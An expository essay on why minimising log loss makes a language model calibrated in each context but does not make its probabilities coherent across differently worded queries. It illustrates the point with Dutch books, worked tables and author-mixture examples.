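# Why calibration in each context under log loss does not make a language model's probabilities coherent across queries

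## Log loss, calibration and coherence: the notions needed

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing and score its predictions with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Log loss rewards calibration, meaning probabilities that match real frequencies, but it scores each prediction separately. Coherence means that the probabilities a model gives to logically related claims are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Forecasters, statisticians and philosophers worked out the theory of both properties long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

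### Next-token prediction and log loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text a model has so far is its context. For each context, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token, which add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability and divides the rest among the other tokens. If one word of the context changes, the model computes a new set of probabilities. Two different prompts are therefore two contexts, even if a human reader would consider them the same question.

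In training, the model makes such a prediction at every position of an existing text, so the correct answer, the next token, is always known. The log loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 for a token given probability 0.9, 2.303 for one given 0.1, and infinite for one given zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all positions. Machine-learning papers also call log loss cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) states that a model that maximises the logarithmic score over a text also minimises the cross-entropy loss.

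Statisticians value this score because it is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the definition. Suppose that outcomes really follow a distribution Q and that a forecaster announces a distribution P. The rule is proper if no P does better on average than Q itself, and strictly proper if every P other than Q does worse. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise; log loss is the same quantity with the sign turned round.)

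We can check this property in a context where the next token is "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise.

| Stated probability of "Yes" | Loss if "Yes" follows | Loss if "No" follows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

The forecast of 0.9 has a lower loss than the forecast of 0.7 on most occasions, but its loss on the other 30% is so much higher that its average loss is worse by 0.154. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the stated distribution, the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the two agree, and here it equals 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1). The remaining 0.611 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself, and no forecast can have a lower average loss.

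Not every plausible score has this property. Under a rule that awarded forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the honest forecaster would score 0.58 on average in this context, one who said 0.9 would score 0.66, and one who claimed certainty would score 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as a warning, because it has intuitive appeal but rewards exaggeration.

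Strict propriety determines where the minimum of the loss lies, but it does not guarantee that a model with finitely many parameters and finite training will reach it.

### Two kinds of calibration

At the exact minimum of log loss, the model's next-token probabilities in each context equal the true conditional frequencies for that context, which is called per-context calibration. Most long contexts occur only once in any collection of text, so "frequency" here means a probability under the process that produces the text, not a count that anyone could make. These frequencies describe what people write next, so how often "Yes" follows a question may be quite different from how likely the claim in the question is to be true.

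Researchers usually measure a weaker property than calibration in each context. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement is that, for every number t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. The equivalent for questions is average calibration, which means that among many queries answered with probability p, a fraction p come out true. Even Dawid's requirement pools all the days that received the same forecast, whatever else distinguished them.

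A model can have perfect average calibration without being calibrated in each context. Suppose "Yes" follows 90% of the time in one context and 50% of the time in another, both contexts are equally common, and a model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.7 in each. "Yes" follows 70% of the time overall, so the model's average calibration is perfect, but its probability is wrong in both contexts. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give an extreme case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A confidence estimate that always equals the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated on the questions being evaluated but carries no information about any one of them. They add that calibration is a property of a model and a set of questions together, so good calibration on the whole set can hide bad calibration on parts of it.

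Calibration in each context implies calibration over all contexts pooled. If the true frequency is 0.7 in every context where the model states 0.7, it is also 0.7 over those contexts together. Minimizing log loss favors the stronger property, calibration in each context. Suppose two equally common contexts have true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.5. A model that states 0.7 in both is calibrated over the pooled contexts, but its average log loss is about 0.10 nats higher than that of a model that states 0.9 and 0.5.

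Both definitions compare a probability with an outcome, not with another probability. As Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration*, calibration measured on one query form (one way of asking about a claim) therefore does not show that the probabilities agree across forms.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

Two claims A and B allow four possible worlds: both true, only A true, only B true, or neither true. If each world has a nonnegative weight and the four weights add up to 1, the probability of a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single choice of weights reproduces all of them.

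- The probability of A plus that of not-A, the complement sum, is 1, because every world falls under exactly one of the two.
- A conjunction is no more probable than either part: the worlds where A and B both hold are among the worlds where A holds.
- The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of A-and-B divided by the probability of A, provided the latter is not zero.

Other papers test the same rules under other names. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls the first rule "normalization" and treats the second as an instance of "monotonicity". Matta and colleagues test the third as "conjunction consistency".

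A set of answers that breaks any of the three rules is incoherent, but answers can satisfy all three and still be incoherent because no set of weights produces them. For example, probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for A-and-B break none of the rules, but they require weights of 0.7 on "only A" and 0.7 on "only B", which add up to more than 1. Coherent answers can also be inaccurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%, which is a terrible forecast even though it is coherent.

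The classical argument for coherence treats a stated probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives 0.7 to A and 0.6 to not-A should then be willing to buy both tickets for a total of 1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer gets back 1 and loses 0.30 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that loses money in every possible world, at the person's own prices, is called a Dutch book.

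The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the two theorems behind the idea. Prices that violate the probability axioms always permit such a book, and prices that obey them never do, given suitable restrictions on the bets. The entry notes that incoherence need not cost anyone money, since an incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker or may decline to bet. A language model places no bets, but the size of the guaranteed loss still measures how far a set of its answers is from the nearest coherent set.

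### Three answers that do not fit together

The 0.7 and 0.6 come from an illustration by Li and colleagues, in which a system gives these probabilities to a claim and its negation for the same case. A third number makes the example rich enough for the rest of the argument. Someone asks a model three questions in three separate prompts, so that no answer is part of the context of another:

| Prompt | Elicited probability |
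|---|---|
| "Is A true?" | 0.70 |
| "Is A false?" | 0.60 |
| "Are A and B both true?" | 0.75 |

An elicited probability is the number that a specified method, the readout, extracts from the model's output. A common readout divides the probability that the answer's first token is "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.56, "No" has 0.24 and other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the elicited probability is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70.

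The probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1.30 instead of 1. The conjunction, at 0.75, is more probable than its own part A, at 0.70. The third rule would require the conditional probability of B given A to be 0.75/0.70, or about 1.07. No probability exceeds 1, so no answer to a fourth prompt asking for it could make the model's answers coherent. A book on "not A" and "A and B" is worse than the one on A and not-A. The two claims cannot both be true, yet their tickets together cost 1.35, so a buyer of both loses at least 0.35.

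Gaps of this size do occur. On 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, Li and colleagues found that the sum of the first-token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, though mostly in the opposite direction, with sums below 1. Other gaps are smaller. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about stock returns and put each question in an independent session, to imitate users who share no context. In one set of answers they print, the return had a probability of 0.4000 of falling within one standard deviation below zero, 0.3833 of falling within one above, and 0.8167 of falling in either range. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but the first two add up to 0.7833 rather than 0.8167.

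Log loss scores each of the three answers separately, against whatever token follows its prompt. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) states that log loss "never scores one proposition across two contexts". If that is right, a model could be calibrated in each context and still give incoherent answers, even at the exact minimum of its loss. Whether it does depends on the true frequencies in the three contexts and on whether anything other than the loss links the answers.

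### Why base models are the test case

The models most people use go through at least two stages of training. Next-token prediction on a large body of text produces a base model. Developers then turn it into a post-trained model by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward outputs that earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with another objective, and a reward for good answers need not favour honest probabilities.

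Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models of very different sizes. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but on mathematics, base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not. They also compared three versions of one model, and found that the base version and the one with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the one trained further on preferences between answers. These results all concern average calibration, since nobody can observe the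 true frequency for a single context.

Post-training does not always worsen calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning alone or reinforcement learning alone, but a slight improvement in a model that had received both. That model's calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.12, compared with 0.146 for its base version. The finding on instruction tuning alone is hard to reconcile with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, and this disagreement is another reason not to treat all post-trained models alike.

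A post-trained model gives ambiguous evidence about the effects of log loss. Reinforcement learning might have made its answers incoherent, or instruction data or a reward for consistency might have made them coherent. Even instruction tuning, which commonly uses log loss, applies it to a small and carefully chosen body of text. In a base model, log loss on ordinary text is the only objective that has shaped the probabilities. But a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so experimenters usually place a few worked examples in the prompt, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with five. Those examples become part of every context they test.

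## Why the loss never compares two contexts

The average loss on a text is a sum with one term for each position where the model predicts a token. Grouping these terms by context shows that the loss never compares the model's probabilities in one context with its probabilities in another.

### The loss as a sum over contexts

Suppose a text has n positions and some of them share a context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", after which different writers continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. The derivation needs three quantities:

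- w(c) is the share of positions whose context is c.
- p_c(t) is the share of those positions at which token t comes next.
- q_c(t) is the probability the model gives to t in context c.

Token t follows context c at n × w(c) × p_c(t) positions, and the loss at each of them is −ln q_c(t). Adding up all positions and dividing by n gives

average loss = Σ_c w(c) × Σ_t p_c(t) × (−ln q_c(t)).

The inner sum is the average loss within one context. Because −ln q_c(t) equals −ln p_c(t) + ln(p_c(t)/q_c(t)), this sum splits into the uncertainty of the next token itself, called the entropy H(p_c), and the excess loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_c ‖ q_c). For the whole text,

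average loss = Σ_c w(c) × [H(p_c) + KL(p_c ‖ q_c)].

Thrampoulidis derives this formula for the counts in a finite training set. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states it for expected loss, where w and p are probabilities under the process that produces the text. The expected version matters more for calibration because, in a finite set, a context that occurs only once is followed by one token 100% of the time, so a model at the exact minimum would reproduce the training text.

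The training text alone determines w and p. During this kind of training, the model always continues existing text, and its predictions never become part of a context. Changing its prediction in one context therefore cannot affect how often another context occurs or what follows it.

### The argument

1. Expected log loss is the weighted sum above, with one term per context.
2. Each term contains the model's prediction for one context and no other.
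3. The sum is therefore smallest when q_c = p_c in every context with positive weight.
4. No term contains a relation between the predictions for two contexts, so any coherence at the minimum comes from the frequencies in the text.

Suppose the model slightly raises its probability of "Yes" after "Is A true?". The resulting change in expected loss depends on the text's frequencies in that context and on the model's current probabilities there. The change is the same whether the model's probability of "Yes" after "Is A false?" is 0.3 or 0.6. A loss that compared the two probabilities might include the squared difference between their sum and 1, which is 0.09 for probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60. The effect of raising the first probability would then depend on the second.

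Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, reach the same result through logic. They treat each prediction as a statement that a token is a valid continuation of a context, and they write training objectives as formulas over these statements. Log loss corresponds to a conjunction stating that every observed token is valid in its context. Other formulas could require two predictions to agree or to exclude each other, but this conjunction does not. In their example, a low loss on "alcohol" after "When driving, it is not safe to drink" does not directly make "alcohol" unlikely after "When driving, it is safe to drink".

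*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) criticises the standard loss because each term covers only one token and ignores how the tokens of a longer continuation relate in meaning. It proposes scoring several tokens together at selected positions. This would connect the words within one answer, but not the answers to two prompts.

The third step follows because no divergence is negative, and a divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Saunshi and colleagues state as a proposition that the text's true conditional distribution is the unique minimiser for every context with positive probability. Contexts with zero probability add nothing to the sum, so the loss does not constrain the model's answers there. A newly invented prompt may have zero probability, or close to it.

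Real models can miss this minimum. The softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. Thrampoulidis notes that a model with finite parameters can therefore only approach the minimum when some tokens never follow a context. Models also usually represent each context and each token with a vector that has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Saunshi and colleagues show that, with the token vectors held fixed, the best such model need not match every frequency. The average of the token vectors weighted by the model's probabilities only has to equal their average weighted by the text's frequencies. This weaker condition also applies to each context separately.

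The number of parameters also limits how freely a model's predictions can vary across contexts. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) defines a model family's capacity as the largest n such that, for any n distinct contexts and any n next-token distributions, some choice of parameters reproduces those distributions in those contexts. This capacity is at most the number of parameters divided by one less than the vocabulary size. A model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could therefore fit arbitrary distributions in at most about 70,000 contexts, far fewer than its training text contains. To do well on the rest, it has to use patterns that many contexts share. The third step describes an ideal model whose predictions can vary freely, but in a real model, shared parameters might link the answers to different queries. Any such link would come from the architecture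 and the training process, because the loss has no term for it.

### The three answers at the minimum

To illustrate the fourth step with the running example, suppose that only "Yes" or "No" ever follows the three prompts, so the elicited probability is the probability of "Yes". Suppose also that in the text, "Yes" follows them with frequencies 0.70, 0.60 and 0.75. One model assigns "Yes" exactly these probabilities. Another assigns it the coherent probabilities 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50.

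| Prompt | Frequency in the text | Incoherent model | Its excess loss | Coherent model | Its excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is A true?" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "Is A false?" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.192 |
| "Are A and B both true?" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.131 |

The incoherent model is calibrated in all three contexts, so its excess loss is exactly zero and no other model does better on this text, even though its answers permit a Dutch book. The coherent model's probabilities differ from the text's frequencies, so its average loss is higher by 0.323 × w, where w is the weight of each prompt. Training on more text of the same kind would not make the incoherent model coherent, because it would only make the model's estimates of the same three frequencies more precise.

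### The objection from a single joint distribution

An autoregressive model predicts each token from those before it, and multiplying these next-token probabilities gives a probability for every possible text. The model therefore defines a single probability distribution over texts, which must obey the probability axioms. On this view, no language model could give the three answers above, whatever loss it was trained with.

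*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that, for texts of a fixed length, the expected next-token loss differs only by a constant from the divergence between the text's distribution over whole sequences and the model's. This divergence is a sum of divergences in single contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. The loss therefore compares two complete joint distributions without comparing one context with another, so the theorem does not support the objection.

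The objection is right that the model is a coherent distribution over texts, but that does not make its probabilities for claims about the world coherent. The probability axioms have different consequences for tokens, strings and propositions.

Within one context, the softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.70 after "Is A true?", "No" can have at most 0.30. If we used that "No" as the model's probability for not-A, the probabilities of A and not-A would never sum to more than 1. But the example's 0.60 for not-A is the probability of "Yes" after "Is A false?", which is a different context with its own set of token probabilities that add up to 1.

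The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) informally define a language model as a collection of next-token distributions, one for each context. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build one probability measure from any such collection. The construction multiplies next-token probabilities to get the probability of each prefix, then assigns that probability to the set of all texts that start with the prefix. A standard theorem extends the assignment to more complicated sets.

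Finite texts may not receive all the probability. In one example from Du and colleagues, a generator can never stop once it produces the letter b, and finite texts have a total probability of only 1/3. The remaining 2/3 belongs to endless sequences, so the axioms still hold on the larger space that includes them. Du and colleagues also prove that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, never lose probability to endless sequences.

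The important word in this construction is "any". Whatever next-token distributions a model has in its various contexts, they fit together into one measure over strings. A requirement that every collection satisfies cannot exclude the collection with 0.70, 0.60 and 0.75. We can write out a distribution over texts that contains all three answers. Let each prompt open 1% of texts:

| How the text begins | Probability |
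|---|---|
| "Is A true?" and then "Yes" | 0.0070 |
| "Is A true?" and then "No" | 0.0030 |
| "Is A false?" and then "Yes" | 0.0060 |
| "Is A false?" and then "No" | 0.0040 |
| "Are A and B both true?" and then "Yes" | 0.0075 |
| "Are A and B both true?" and then "No" | 0.0025 |
| Anything else | 0.9700 |

Every text falls into exactly one row, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) calls these prefix probabilities, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn text extends the given beginning. Dividing 0.0070 by 0.0100 gives back 0.70, and the other prompts likewise give 0.60 and 0.75. Nobody could make a Dutch book against these probabilities as long as the bets are about which text appears. The sure loss arises only when the "Yes" in the first row counts as a bet on A and the "Yes" in the third as a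 bet on not-A. As textual events the two do not conflict, and each could have almost any probability regardless of the other's.

Putting both questions into one text does not change this. People contradict themselves in writing, and if some texts answer "Yes" to "Is A true?" and then "Yes" to "Is A false?", such a text should have positive probability. The chain rule relates the probability of the whole string to the probabilities of its parts, but it does not rule out the contradiction.

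The blog post *What does a language model model?* points out that the predictor itself defines only next-token distributions. The joint distribution comes from the procedure that adds each chosen token to the context and predicts again, and a different procedure would produce a different joint distribution. An experimenter who reads the first-token probability after three separate prompts does not use that procedure.

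A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Are language models rational?* that a token's probability is not yet a degree of belief in a proposition. They propose measuring the model's credence in p, its strength of belief, by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of all affirming and denying replies. This includes replies like "I couldn't agree more" as well as "Yes" and "No". The credence in not-p comes from a different question with its own replies, and nothing in this definition makes the two credences add up to 1.

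Frequencies in text can also differ from frequencies in the world. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that the two match only when the text consists of faithful reports by people who observed the events, which is rare. They cite a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

Wagner and Abend also discuss two prompts that look like the same question. One is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", and the other quotes it and asks which word is most likely to follow. An earlier study expected a perfect model to give the next word the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend disagree, because a model can be right in both contexts with different probabilities. After the unfinished sentence, the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue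 with it. After the question, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because anyone trying to answer correctly would name the most likely word.

Some training proposals do include variables for propositions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that represents "source S asserted X" and "X is true" as separate variables, so that one fact can help explain what several sources wrote. Ordinary log loss does not require a model to have a variable for A on which its answers to all three prompts depend.

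### Frequencies and evidence

Real frequencies are coherent when they describe the same cases. The shares of rainy and dry days, for example, add up to 1 because every day counts towards exactly one of them. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) states that judgments which perfectly reflect true frequencies are coherent, and this holds under the same condition. The frequencies in log loss, however, come from different collections of text. If 1,000 texts contain "Is A true?" and 1,000 others contain "Is A false?", the answer can be "Yes" in 700 of the first group and 600 of the second without any contradiction.

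Another defence is that answers reflecting these different frequencies are rational, because a question's wording is evidence about the writer and a good predictor should use it. For example, texts that ask whether a claim is false may more often go on to reject it. Dragonevskiy grants this for predicting the training text, but his objection concerns how people use the answers. A user chooses a wording freely, so the choice is not evidence about whether A is true, and the user expects it to make no difference. The user decides which prompts count as the same question, and log loss contains no information about that decision.

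This defence shows that the model has not made an error of inference, but it does not make the three numbers usable as probabilities of A, not-A and A-and-B, which is how someone asking the questions would normally interpret them.

### Coherent answers without a consistency term

The coherent model in the example had excess log loss only because the text's frequencies were incoherent. If the frequencies had been 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50, the incoherent model would have had excess loss instead. The dominance theorem gives the conditions under which a coherent set of answers scores better than an incoherent one in every possible world. It does not conflict with this result, because it scores all the answers against the truth of the claims in a single world.

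Trained models could still be coherent even though the loss has no term that compares two contexts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven current models, none trained with an explicit penalty for this kind of inconsistency, on 1,590 prompts each. The models read a short set of records, such as an inspection log, and had to infer a hidden state z from it. In separate calls, they then gave the probability of a claim X, of each possible state, and of X given each state. By the law of total probability, P(X) should equal the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over all the states.

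The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed this equality by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 0.5, those gaps are about two and three percentage points. Every question had an exact correct answer, so a model could be coherent by answering each one correctly, without comparing its answers. These models are post-trained, so the result cannot show what log loss alone produces, but it does show that a missing consistency term need not lead to large inconsistencies. In a base model, gaps could also be small because the frequencies in the text are already consistent with each other or because the same parameters serve many contexts.

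## What the exact optimum inherits from the text

At the exact minimum of log loss, a model's answers are coherent if the frequencies in its training text are coherent. These frequencies are guaranteed to be coherent if writers answer questions truthfully and choose their wording independently of what is true. Ordinary text does not fully meet either condition.

### Conditions for a coherent optimum

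Suppose a text consists of short passages, each about a different case, such as a patient or a football match. Every passage opens with the same background. The writer then asks one question in one of several query forms, and "Yes" or "No" follows. Let φ_i be the claim that form i asks about, so that φ_i is A for the positive wording, not-A for the negated wording and A-and-B for the conjunction. Two conditions together guarantee a coherent optimum, provided that every form occurs at least sometimes:

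- Truthful answers: "Yes" follows form i exactly when φ_i is true of the case.
- Uninformative wording: writers choose form i equally often in every possible world, whatever is true of the case.

The proof has four steps.

1. At the optimum, the probability of "Yes" after form i equals the frequency P(Yes | i) in the text.
2. Because the answers are truthful, P(Yes | i) = P(φ_i | i), the share of cases in which φ_i holds among those that writers ask about in form i.
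3. Because the wording is uninformative, P(φ_i | i) = P(φ_i), the share among all cases.
4. The shares P(φ_i) all come from one distribution over possible worlds, so they are coherent.

For example, take 1,000 cases. A and B both hold in 500 of them, only A in 200, only B in 100 and neither in 200. Writers ask "Is A true?" 50% of the time, "Is A false?" 20% of the time and "Are A and B both true?" 30% of the time, in the same proportions whichever of A and B hold. The answer is then "Yes" for 350 of the 500 uses of the first question, 60 of the 200 uses of the second and 150 of the 300 uses of the third. The optimum gives 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50, which are coherent. "Is A false?" has less weight in the loss than "Is A true?" because it is rarer, but this does not change the optimum.

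The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If answers are truthful, the frequency of "Yes" after "Is A false?" is 1 minus the share of A among the cases that attract this wording. Therefore

complement sum = 1 + P(A | positive wording) − P(A | negated wording).

The sum is 1 whenever A is equally common among the cases where writers use each wording. Habit, age or mood can influence which wording a writer uses without affecting coherence, as long as they are unrelated to A.

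Informative wording also matters only for claims that the context leaves open. Truthful writers always answer "Yes" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and always "No" to its negation, so the optimum gives 1 and 0 regardless of who asks which question. Whether "the patient" has a fever differs from passage to passage, and there the choice of wording can distort the frequencies. For settled facts, only false answers can make the exact optimum incoherent. (A real model may be unsure of a settled fact, but then it has not reached the optimum.)

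### Truthful answers to selected questions

Suppose now that every answer is still true but that writers tend to use the wording that fits the facts. A holds in half of all cases. Writers use the positive wording in 80% of the cases where A holds and in 40% of those where it does not, and they use the negated wording otherwise. In 1,000 cases, this gives the following counts:

| | "Is A true?" | "Is A false?" |
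|---|---|---|
| A holds (500 cases) | 400, answer "Yes" | 100, answer "No" |
| A does not hold (500 cases) | 200, answer "No" | 300, answer "Yes" |
| Frequency of "Yes" | 400/600 = 0.667 | 300/400 = 0.750 |

The optimum reproduces both frequencies. It is calibrated in each context, and no writer has made a mistake, but the complement sum is 1.417. Someone who bought tickets on A and on not-A at these prices would lose 0.417 whether or not A is true.

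The sum can also fall below 1. If writers used the positive wording in 40% of the cases where A is true and in 80% of the cases where A is false, the optimum would assign a probability of 0.333 to A and 0.250 to not-A. Text might have this pattern when people mostly ask "Is it true that...?" about rumours they are about to refute.

Selection can produce a conjunction error in the same way. Suppose A and B both hold in 30% of cases, and A holds without B in another 20%. Each writer asks either "Is A true?" or "Are A and B both true?", choosing the second question in 60% of the cases where both claims hold and in 10% of the rest. In 1,000 cases, writers ask about the conjunction 250 times and the answer is "Yes" 180 times. They ask about A 750 times and the answer is "Yes" 300 times. The optimum therefore gives the conjunction a probability of 0.72 but A a probability of only 0.40.

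These examples qualify Hofweber and colleagues' argument that a model trained on incoherent text should itself be incoherent if it has learned the text properly. In their view, people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so coherence is a reasonable demand on people but not on a pretrained model. They make a possible exception for models trained on text selected for its truth. To work out which norms apply to a model, they distinguish text that is true by design from text that merely happens to be true. The distinction makes no difference to the probabilities at the optimum, and neither kind of truth is enough to make them coherent. The text in the selection example contains no falsehood or contradiction, since each case receives one question and one correct answer. Filtering a training text for accuracy would remove false answers but would not change how writers choose their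 questions.

### Authors who disagree

People often write opposite things about the same claim, so some of what they write must be false, but disagreement alone does not make the optimum incoherent. Suppose that each writer has coherent probabilities and answers "Yes" to a question with the probability he or she gives the claim. (A writer with settled views always gives the same answer to a given question.) Suppose also that the same mix of writers answers every form of query. The optimum's answer to each question is then the average of the writers' probabilities. Each writer's probabilities correspond to a set of weights on possible worlds. Averaging these sets gives another set of weights that reproduces the optimum's answers, so those answers are coherent too.

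A model can also inherit coherent probabilities from text whose answers are consistent but not all true. Wagner and Abend give an example, based on a survey of American adults, in which 80% of answers to a question about the Earth's shape are "round", 10% are "flat" and 10% express uncertainty. If the same people answered "Is the Earth round?" and "Is the Earth flat?" in line with these views, a readout that compares only "Yes" and "No" would give "Yes" probabilities of 0.889 and 0.111. These add up to 1, so the model would be coherent, though inaccurate about the Earth.

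The average stops being coherent when the mix of writers differs between contexts. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case in Theorem 7 of *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two authors contribute equally to a text. Author 1 always asserts a claim φ, author 2 always asserts not-φ, and each is consistent. Author 1 uses style c₁ with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and style c₂ otherwise, while author 2 has these probabilities swapped. The number ρ, which is greater than 0, measures how closely style follows authorship. Style would reveal nothing about the author if ρ were 0, and it identifies the author when ρ is 1.

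A model at the optimum predicts that φ will follow style c₁ as often as author 1 is the one writing in that style. By Bayes' rule,

P(author 1 | c₁) = ½ × (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2.

The same calculation for c₂ gives (1 − ρ)/2. A trader can buy a ticket on φ in the style where it is cheaper and sell one in the other style. The tickets pay the same amount in every possible world, so their payoffs cancel and the trader keeps the price difference ρ.

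With ρ = 0.4, the claim φ gets a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other, and the trader gains 0.4. Within each style the answers are coherent, since not-φ gets 0.3 where φ gets 0.7. But someone who asked about φ in the first style and not-φ in the second would get 0.7 both times, and the two probabilities would sum to 1.4 instead of 1.

The theorem gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, which is correct for one share on each side. Elsewhere, the preprint limits a trader's total stake to one share, counting shares bought and sold together. The trader can then hold only half a share on each side, so the profit is ρ/2, or 0.2 in the example. The preprint uses this halved figure in its experiments when it compares prices across question formats. The figure also agrees with the preprint's measure of incoherence as a distance, because the nearest coherent answer is 0.5 in both styles and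 each actual answer is 0.2 away from it. The correction halves the size of the effect, but the optimum is still incoherent whenever ρ is positive.

A model that recognised authors better would use style more fully and so come closer to the incoherent optimum. The theorem does not determine how large ρ is in real text, where there are many authors and few of them differ on every claim, so this would have to be measured.

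The same effect can explain the probabilities of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for not-A in the running example. They would arise if believers in A wrote 70% of the answers to the positive wording but 40% of those to the negated wording.

In an earlier experiment, a network learned to identify authors in this way. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has one author, who includes only propositions that he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them by next-token prediction, without author labels.

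The articles the network generated reflected individual authors. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while 36% could only have come from an O-type author. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

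The network therefore adapted to the apparent author of each context, as the optimum requires, and its articles together did not reflect any single set of beliefs. Andreas concludes that a model trained on incompatible authors represents only the beliefs of the authors it infers from each context, and that there is no reason to expect it to have its own belief about a disputed proposition. On this view, an elicited probability of 0.7 describes the likely writers of the answer, and a different probability in another context is not evidence of a malfunction.

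### Writers who are themselves incoherent

The O-type authors add incoherence that does not depend on style. Suppose A-type authors believe p, B-type authors believe not-p, and O-type authors believe both. If the three types were equally common and answered according to their beliefs, two thirds of authors would say "Yes" to p and two thirds would say "Yes" to not-p. The optimum would then have a complement sum of 1.333 even if the context revealed nothing about the author. A-type and B-type authors each contribute a sum of 1 to the average and O-type authors contribute 2, so the complement sum in any context is 1 plus the probability that the author is O-type.

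Real writers also have incoherent opinions. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken, very bright and, as a student, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second seemed more probable to 85% of them, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people judge by representativeness, that is, by how well a description fits their image of Linda, and the added detail improves the fit.

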